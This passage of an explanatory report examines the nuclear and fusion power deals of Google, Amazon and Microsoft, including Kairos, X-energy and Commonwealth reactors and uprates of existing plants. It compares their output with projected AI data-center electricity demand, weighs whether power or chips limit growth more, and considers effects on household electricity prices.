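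Nobody has run a reactor of this type, and Kairos is developing it in stages. It built three test units without nuclear fuel and then started on Hermes, a reactor in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that will produce 35 MW of heat and no electricity. The NRC issued the construction permit in late 2023, and Kairos poured the first concrete in May 2025, according to Modern Power Systems. Kairos later asked the NRC to extend the completion deadline to April 30, 2029, citing delays "associated with the first-of-a-kind nature" of the reactor. It now expects to finish in 2028, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulator extends Hermes 1 reactor construction deadline*.

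Kairos broke ground in April 2026 on Hermes 2, which is meant to supply up to 50 MW for Google's benefit. The permits the NRC granted in 2024 cover a smaller plant, with two test reactors that produce 35 MW of heat each and 20 MW of electricity between them (28 MW by other accounts), according to the American Nuclear Society's *Kairos Power breaks ground on first power-producing reactor in Oak Ridge*. Making 50 MW of electricity from 70 MW of heat would require 71% efficiency, and good steam plants reach about 45%. To supply 50 MW, Hermes 2 therefore has to produce more heat than the plant the NRC reviewed in 2024, and the permit has to change.

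Kairos Power says that Hermes 2 will build on lessons from Hermes. If Hermes is complete in 2028, Kairos will have about two years to learn from it before Hermes 2 is due to deliver power. That falls to about one year if Hermes takes until the deadline Kairos requested, and most of Hermes 2 will have to be built by that deadline.

### X-energy and the gas-cooled reactor

X-energy's Xe-100 uses similar pebbles but cools them with helium gas. Each reactor turns 200 MW of heat into 80 MW of electricity. Pebbles move slowly down through the core while operators add fresh ones at the top, so the reactor can refuel without stopping. Because the particles' coating survives very high temperatures, X-energy expects to need an emergency planning zone of only 400 meters, compared with 10 miles around a conventional plant.

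X-energy's design has a better track record than Kairos's, because China has run a plant with helium-cooled pebble-bed reactors commercially since 2023. X-energy therefore has less to prove about the physics than about cost.

The most advanced Xe-100 project, ahead of Amazon's, is at a Dow chemical site in Seadrift, Texas. In November 2026 the NRC issued a construction permit for four reactors there, after a review that kept to its 18-month schedule. But Dow has not committed the money to build them. It expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027, with construction possible later in the decade and startup early in the next, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). The federal program supporting the plant chose X-energy in 2020 and aimed to have a reactor running within seven years.

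Amazon's plant, the Cascade Advanced Energy Facility near Richland, Washington, is further behind. The Texas permit was the NRC's first for any pebble-bed reactor, so Cascade cannot have one yet. The NRC should be able to reuse much of its Texas review because the design is the same, and Clay Sell, X-energy's chief executive, expects later customers to benefit. But if both plants met their target dates in the early 2030s, X-energy would deliver its first eight reactors at nearly the same time, and Cascade would have little chance to learn from problems in Texas.

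A fuel shortage could also delay both Google's and Amazon's reactors. The Xe-100 needs uranium enriched to about 15%, three times the level in an ordinary reactor, and Kairos depends on the same material. Russia was for years the only commercial source, and American production is still small. X-energy is building a factory in Oak Ridge to make the fuel pebbles, but the factory needs enriched uranium too.

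### Commonwealth's tokamak

A tokamak holds a doughnut-shaped plasma steady for seconds or longer, whereas Helion squeezes a ring of plasma for less than a millisecond. Commonwealth's tokamak will use deuterium and tritium as fuel. A thick blanket around the plasma will absorb the neutrons' energy as heat, which will make steam for a turbine, so the design doesn't need Helion's direct recovery of electricity. But the turbine will convert less than half of the heat into electricity, and the blanket will have to make new tritium from lithium, which nobody has done at the scale of a power plant.

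Commonwealth's advantage is its magnets. Because fusion power rises with the fourth power of the field, a stronger field can make up for a tokamak's low beta. SPARC, the test machine Commonwealth is assembling in Devens, Massachusetts, should have a field of 12.2 tesla at the center of the plasma. ITER, the giant international tokamak under construction in France, is designed for 5.3. At equal beta, SPARC would produce

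(12.2 / 5.3)⁴ ≈ 28

times as much fusion power per cubic meter, which lets it be far smaller. The coils use high-temperature superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance in stronger fields than older superconductors can tolerate. Commonwealth and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a large test magnet at 20 tesla in 2021.

Scientists from MIT and Commonwealth described the physics of SPARC in a series of papers in the *Journal of Plasma Physics* in 2020. They predicted that its fusion power would be about 11 times the heating power entering the plasma, and more than twice the heating power even if the plasma held its heat considerably worse than expected. Outsiders can check those predictions against decades of results from other tokamaks. Helion has published much less that outsiders can check, so Commonwealth is clearly more credible on this count.

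Commonwealth has still not shown that SPARC works. The predicted ratio leaves out the electricity used by the magnets' cooling and other equipment. SPARC also has no turbine, so it would not supply power to the grid even if it fully succeeded. In January 2026 Commonwealth announced that it had installed the first of SPARC's 18 main magnets, and it hoped to switch the machine on in 2027.

ARC, the plant in Virginia, would follow in the early 2030s. That leaves Commonwealth about five years to learn from SPARC, finish the design, obtain a license and build a 400 MW station of a kind no one has built. ARC would also connect to PJM's grid, and Commonwealth has no old power plant whose connection rights it could transfer to ARC.

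### Buying more from reactors already running

In October 2026 Google and Amazon turned to reactors already operating. Google signed a 20-year PPA that will pay for uprates at 11 Constellation reactors in Illinois, Pennsylvania and New Jersey. An uprate raises a reactor's output by upgrading its equipment, for example with a more efficient turbine. The uprates should add 890 MW in total, or about 81 MW per reactor, which is slightly more than one Xe-100 would produce. Constellation will invest more than $4.3 billion and expects the first uprate by 2028, according to World Nuclear News' *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations* (2026). The rest should follow before the end of 2032, according to Peterson Corio's *Why we're backing America's existing nuclear plants* (2026).

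Amazon's deal is for Calvert Cliffs, a 1,790 MW plant in Maryland. The deal supports $3 billion of investment that will add 190 MW and extend the plant's life, according to World Nuclear News' *Constellation, Amazon agree nuclear-focused power purchase deal* (2026).

The announced costs per kilowatt of added capacity are about $1,900 at Crane, $4,800 for Google's uprates and at least $6,250 for ARC. The figure for Calvert Cliffs is almost $16,000, but this is misleading because some of the money presumably goes toward keeping the existing 1,790 MW running. That existing capacity counts as additional only if the plant would otherwise have closed.

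The same doubt applies to Google's second agreement with Constellation, for 2,700 MW from existing plants over 15 years. It is three times the size of the uprates and adds no new capacity. Constellation says the agreement gives the plants the certain revenue they need to stay open. Dominguez has called existing plants the "bedrock" of the early data economy, arguing that data centers can't wait for new ones. He has an interest in saying so because he sells the plants' output, but the buyers seem to agree. By Google's count, its deals for uprates and restarts will bring more than 1,500 MW to the American grid, about three times the 500 MW planned under its agreement with Kairos.

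### Which type will arrive first

Restarts and uprates will very probably deliver power before any of the new designs. The work that remains is better evidence for this than the dates the companies have announced. Crane's reactor ran for 45 years, and its owner has to repair it, fuel it and get permission to run it. Kairos has to do the equivalent work for a reactor type that has never operated, and Commonwealth has to do it after an experiment that may not succeed.

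But the type that comes first may not be the one that could supply the most power later. Owners are reviving three closed nuclear plants in the United States, with a combined capacity of 2,250 MW. They chose plants in good enough condition to save, so there may be few others worth reopening once these are running. Uprates are limited too, because each reactor's output can be raised only so far. A factory for small reactors could in principle keep producing them for decades, even if the first one arrived five years late.

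The sample also leaves out failures. NuScale, another developer of small reactors, planned a plant in Idaho for a group of Utah towns and abandoned it in 2023, after the estimated cost rose to $9.3 billion. No technology company was the customer, so lists of AI power deals omit the project. Microsoft, Google and Amazon could choose among many developers and presumably picked the ones that looked strongest, so small reactors in general will probably do worse than the ones these companies chose.

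The comparison is also skewed because some projects are much closer to their target dates than others. Crane's target is less than a year away, so a serious problem would probably have shown by now. Cascade and ARC have had little time to fall behind schedule, and a project due in the "early 2030s" can slip by two or three years without its stated target changing.

Hermes 2 has the earliest planned date of the new designs, and its developer has started building. The Xe-100 is similar to a reactor already operating in China, but its customer has not committed. Each type has only one developer, so nobody can separate the merits of salt or helium as a coolant from the quality of the company's management or the patience of its investors. Hermes 2 is perhaps slightly more likely to start operating first, though probably after 2030. Helion's 2028 date would put a fusion plant on the grid before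 either of them, and the delays at Hermes and SPARC are further reason to doubt that date.

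## AI's demand for power compared with what the deals supply

If every developer keeps to its current schedule, three of the plants will be running by the end of 2030: Crane, Helion's Orion and Kairos's Hermes 2. Their combined capacity of 935 MW is close to what the computers in one of today's largest AI data centers can draw. Over a year they would supply less than 2% of the extra electricity that the world's data centers will probably use by then.

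### Measured and projected demand

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centers worldwide used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than the year before. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, which the IEA published in April 2026, projects that they will use 950 TWh in 2030. The agency's November outlook put the 2030 figure at roughly 1,000 TWh if governments follow their stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* cites a similar forecast of 1,065 TWh from the consultancy Deloitte.

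Data centers also store files and run websites, so AI accounts for only part of these totals. AI accounts for about three quarters of the projected rise, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The IEA also expects AI-focused data centers to triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030. If both figures are right, those centers used about 175 to 195 TWh in 2025, an average of 20 to 22 gigawatts (GW, or thousands of megawatts).

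Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates power demand from chip sales instead. It multiplies the number of AI chips that the main manufacturers have sold by each chip's maximum rated power, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other equipment. The result for all chips sold through 2025 is about 30 GW. This assumes that every chip runs at maximum power at the same time, so it should exceed average use. It also describes the end of a year of fast growth, while the IEA's figure covers the whole year. Chips stored in warehouses because no powered building is ready for them would widen the gap between the two estimates further, but neither estimate shows how many there are.

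Forecasts for the United States vary much more. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic expected American AI to need at least 50 GW by 2028. The same year Epoch AI and EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, predicted that American AI's power demand would pass 50 GW by 2030, up from about 5 GW, according to T&D World's *EPRI, Epoch AI Joint Report Forecasts Surging Power Demand*. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky 2026) extends the recent trend to reach 100 GW by the end of the decade. The IEA's 1,000 TWh is an average of 114 GW for all the world's data centers combined, including those not used for AI.

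Part of this gap comes from comparing peak capacity with average use. The IEA's projection also reflects its view that bottlenecks in energy equipment and chips have made the most aggressive near-term scenarios less likely. The 1,000 TWh figure is a forecast of what data centers will be able to use, which may be less than their owners want, so it doesn't prove that supply will keep up with demand.

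All these numbers are somewhat doubtful. Koomey and Masanet write in *Understanding AI Energy Use* that many recent assessments of AI's effects lack rigor, and the IEA is still asking technology companies to disclose their energy use more systematically.

### Why computing grows faster than electricity use

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, which means it doubles every nine months, Epoch AI estimates. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Electricity use grows more slowly because each generation of chips does more calculations with the same energy. Hardware efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, so the power needed by each quarter's new chips grows by about

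2.5 / 1.4 ≈ 1.8 times a year.

At that rate it doubles every 14 months. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months and the record for power every ten. Those rates mean growth of 3.3 and 2.3 times a year, and their ratio is again 1.4. Epoch calculates some sites' power from the chips inside them, so the match is less impressive than it looks.

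The amount of useful work AI does is growing even faster. In *Data Insights*, Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year.

People have responded by giving AI much heavier tasks. Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot takes about 0.6 watt-hours, less than a microwave uses in ten seconds. Reasoning, video and agent tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as simple text tasks, according to the IEA. A task needing a thousand times Ostrovsky's figure would use 0.6 kilowatt-hours, and fifty such tasks would use about as much electricity as an average American household does in a day.

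### What the three plants could add

Crane has the safest date, the second half of 2027. Orion is due to start in 2028, although Helion no longer promises to deliver electricity that year. Kairos still gives 2030 as the date for Hermes 2, which leaves no room for delay. The table assumes all three start up and run at full power all year. The last column shows their output as a share of the 515 TWh rise the IEA projects.

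| Plant | Capacity | Yearly output | Share of projected rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crane (Microsoft) | 835 MW | 7.3 TWh | 1.4% |
| Orion (Microsoft) | 50 MW | 0.44 TWh | 0.09% |
| Hermes 2 (Google) | 50 MW | 0.44 TWh | 0.09% |
| Total | 935 MW | 8.2 TWh | 1.6% |

At the projected pace, data centers' yearly consumption will grow by 8.2 TWh every 29 days. If Orion and Hermes 2 both failed, the deals' total supply would fall by only 11%, so doubts about new reactors and fusion hardly affect this comparison.

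The three American plants' 935 MW is under 2% of the 50 GW that Epoch and EPRI predicted for AI in the United States alone.

Colossus 2, the Tennessee data center of Elon Musk's SpaceX, has about 946 MW of IT power, which is the electricity its computers can draw. It was the largest AI data center until the Amazon and Anthropic site at New Carlisle overtook it with about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch estimates these figures from the chips at a site when it knows them, and otherwise from the cooling equipment visible in satellite and other images. Epoch says its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

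To account for cooling and other overhead at a site like Colossus 2, Epoch usually multiplies this figure by 1.4, which gives a peak of about 1,320 MW for the whole facility. The three plants together would cover about 70% of that.

Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 MW of IT power in 2028, or about 2,700 MW of total peak power with the multiplier of 1.2 that Epoch uses for the biggest cloud companies. Crane and Orion together would meet about a third of that peak.

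Plants due later would help more, if they are built. Amazon and X-energy aim to have 5,000 MW by 2039. That capacity would yield about 44 TWh a year, or 8.5% of the rise in demand that the IEA expects by 2030.

### What powers data centers now

Most data centers get their electricity from the grid, and most developers would prefer to keep using it. Ostrovsky estimates that about 65% of data centers' energy in 2026 is nonrenewable, up from 60% in 2020, because new sites rely on natural gas.

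Some data centers burn gas on site. When xAI, Musk's AI company, opened its first Memphis data center in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so it installed 422 MW of gas turbines, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026). It had a 140 MW data center running in 122 days, and no nuclear project could have supplied the power nearly that fast. University of Tennessee researchers found that nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates respiratory disease, spiked in nearby neighborhoods after the turbines arrived.

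Other developers want to copy xAI on a far larger scale. The biggest campuses they proposed in 2025 would each need several gigawatts and would run on their own off-grid power, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026). But the IEA checked satellite images of American on-site gas projects and found that only about a fifth had begun clearing land or building. It still expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to power data centers by 2030, which is 16 to 29 times the capacity of Crane, Orion and Hermes 2 combined.

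Solar power and batteries have grown quickly too. In Texas, peak solar output rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025, and batteries went from almost nothing to 8.6 GW, Works in Progress reports. If solar farms average a quarter of their peak, the increase equals about seven times the output of the three nuclear and fusion plants. That power serves all of Texas, though, not just data centers, and most batteries run down within a few hours. The University of Houston's *Growing the US electricity system* identifies gas, solar and batteries as the sources most likely to meet new demand in the short and medium term.

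Existing reactors are the other quick source of power. Constellation signed contracts for about 920 MW of nuclear power in the second quarter of 2026, of which 890 MW will come from existing generation, according to Nuclear News. Constellation named only one customer, the retailer Walmart, so AI companies are competing with other buyers for these plants.

### Whether electricity or chips run short first

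The United States has plenty of generating capacity for most of the year. Its coal plants and efficient gas plants ran at an average of 50% to 55% of capacity over the past decade, according to S&P Global's *Navigating US data center energy demand*. But a grid has to meet demand in every hour, and S&P Global expects supply to be tight in the near term when demand peaks, such as on the hottest summer afternoons. Works in Progress also argues that there is no energy shortage and blames the process for connecting new plants and customers. The median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023.

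By October 2025, data centers wanting 143.5 GW had asked to connect to the main Texas grid, where demand has never exceeded 85.9 GW. Many of these projects will never be built, since developers often apply in several places for one project. Applicants have withdrawn 72% of the connection requests made since 2000. If data centers withdrew the same share, about 40 GW would remain, nearly half of the grid's record demand.

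Power equipment is also scarce. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* reports that buyers now wait four or five years for transformers that used to take 24 to 30 months. It also says nearly half of the 12 GW of data centers planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation because of shortages of power hardware. At Stargate, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, developers hoped for as many as 20 buildings, but the grid could supply only eight until new lines were ready, The Information reported. An OpenAI manager said the company had almost considered assembling its own transformers. Local opposition is another obstacle, and some communities have imposed moratoriums on data centers, GeekWire reported.

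*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, starts from the premise that electricity is the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing. According to Works in Progress, Sam Altman made a similar argument to Congress, saying that how much AI the world gets will depend on how much energy it has. He may well be right, but he has also backed Helion.

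Ho, Edelman and colleagues at Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is "less of a bottleneck than you think", and Ostrovsky, also at Epoch, thinks American supply will probably keep up. Their main reason is that electricity costs much less than chips. Stargate's Abilene site will cost well over $40 billion and draw up to 1.2 GW. Spread over five years, $40 billion is $8 billion a year. Running the site at full power would cost about $1.05 billion a year at $100 per megawatt-hour, so doubling the price of electricity would raise the yearly total by less than 12%. A year's delay with the chips already bought would waste about $8 billion, so it would make sense for the owner to pay a large premium for power that comes sooner.

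This shows that price won't stop the build-out, but the supply of turbines still limits it. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and the IEA doubts that on-site gas is a faster route for the industry as a whole. A site without a grid connection also needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in load. One company can get turbines sooner by outbidding another, as xAI perhaps did, but the other then has to wait longer. High prices should eventually lead manufacturers to build more factories, which is why the IEA sees room for faster growth after 2030.

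Flexible demand could help sooner. According to Ostrovsky, the United States would gain 76 GW of spare capacity if data centers cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, at the hours when the grid is under most strain. That cut is equivalent to switching off completely for 22 hours a year. At Abilene, it would leave about $20 million worth of equipment time unused, far less than the cost of waiting a year for a connection. Ostrovsky concedes that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy. Training runs need steady power and are technically hard to interrupt.

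The supply of AI chips faces a tighter limit, set by high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025, so they can get little more by outbidding other industries. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. Memory has since run short, and the IEA expects that shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

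Data centers use only about 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). But electricity is hard to move and data centers cluster in a few places, so AI companies can't easily bid for much of the rest. A company can ship a chip from Texas to Ohio in a day, while a new transmission line takes years to build.

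A lack of power at one site can badly hurt its owner but barely changes the world's total computing, because as long as chips are scarce, the chips meant for that site can go somewhere else. Power would limit the total only if so many sites ran late that chips began to pile up. Chip sales are still growing 2.5 times a year, and buyers would be unlikely to keep that up for long if they had nowhere to plug the chips in. Even Abilene, a site famous for its power troubles, had about 824 MW of IT power by November 2026, or roughly 1,150 MW with overhead, which is close to the 1.2 GW planned for mid-2026. Chips therefore look like the tighter limit on AI worldwide for now, though that could reverse if memory production recovers faster than the supply of turbines and transformers.

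### Existing reactors and household bills

Additionality, meaning whether a deal adds new generation, is most in question for contracts with existing reactors. Suppose a new data center needs 1,000 MW and buys the whole output of a 1,000 MW reactor that has supplied the same grid for decades. The reactor's output doesn't change, so other plants, often gas-fired, have to generate another 1,000 MW, and the market price tends to rise. The data center can report that it runs on clean power and may have fixed its own price, while households pay the higher market price.

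The same price rise would occur if the data center signed no contract and bought from the grid, because the new demand causes it. The contract helps other customers only if it keeps open a reactor that would otherwise have closed, or if it pays for extra output, as Google's deal for uprates does. Constellation argues, fairly, that data centers can't wait for new plants, but this means that for some years they will draw on supply that other people already use.

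It is hard to say how much this has cost households. A 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which Ostrovsky cites, found that American states whose electricity use grew tended to have lower average retail prices. Extra sales spread the fixed cost of power lines over more units of electricity. But companies also look for cheap, plentiful power when they choose where to build data centers, so the study doesn't prove that data centers lower bills. The conservative America First Policy Institute finds no evidence that data centers are a major driver of household rates so far, but it still wants them to build, bring or buy their own power.

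The case for harm is strongest in PJM, the grid that includes both Crane and the data centers of northern Virginia. In 2025, electricity suppliers there paid $14.7 billion at auction to guarantee future capacity, up from $2.2 billion a year earlier. Works in Progress attributes the increase to the queue of projects waiting to connect to the grid, and says the bill would have been 63% lower if 30% of the renewable projects in the queue had been running. The bill would still have been about $5.4 billion, more than twice the previous year's.

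Wholesale prices in the region were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year before, and PJM's independent market monitor attributes up to a quarter of the increase, or 19 percentage points, to data centers. Some observers blame PJM's demand forecasts rather than the data centers. They point out that prices rose much less in Texas, which also has many data centers but relies less on forecasts to set prices. Household bills rise by a smaller percentage than wholesale prices because they also cover power lines and other regulated costs.

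Crane should lower PJM's prices slightly, since it adds 835 MW that the grid would otherwise lack, but a single new data center that used as much power would offset the effect.
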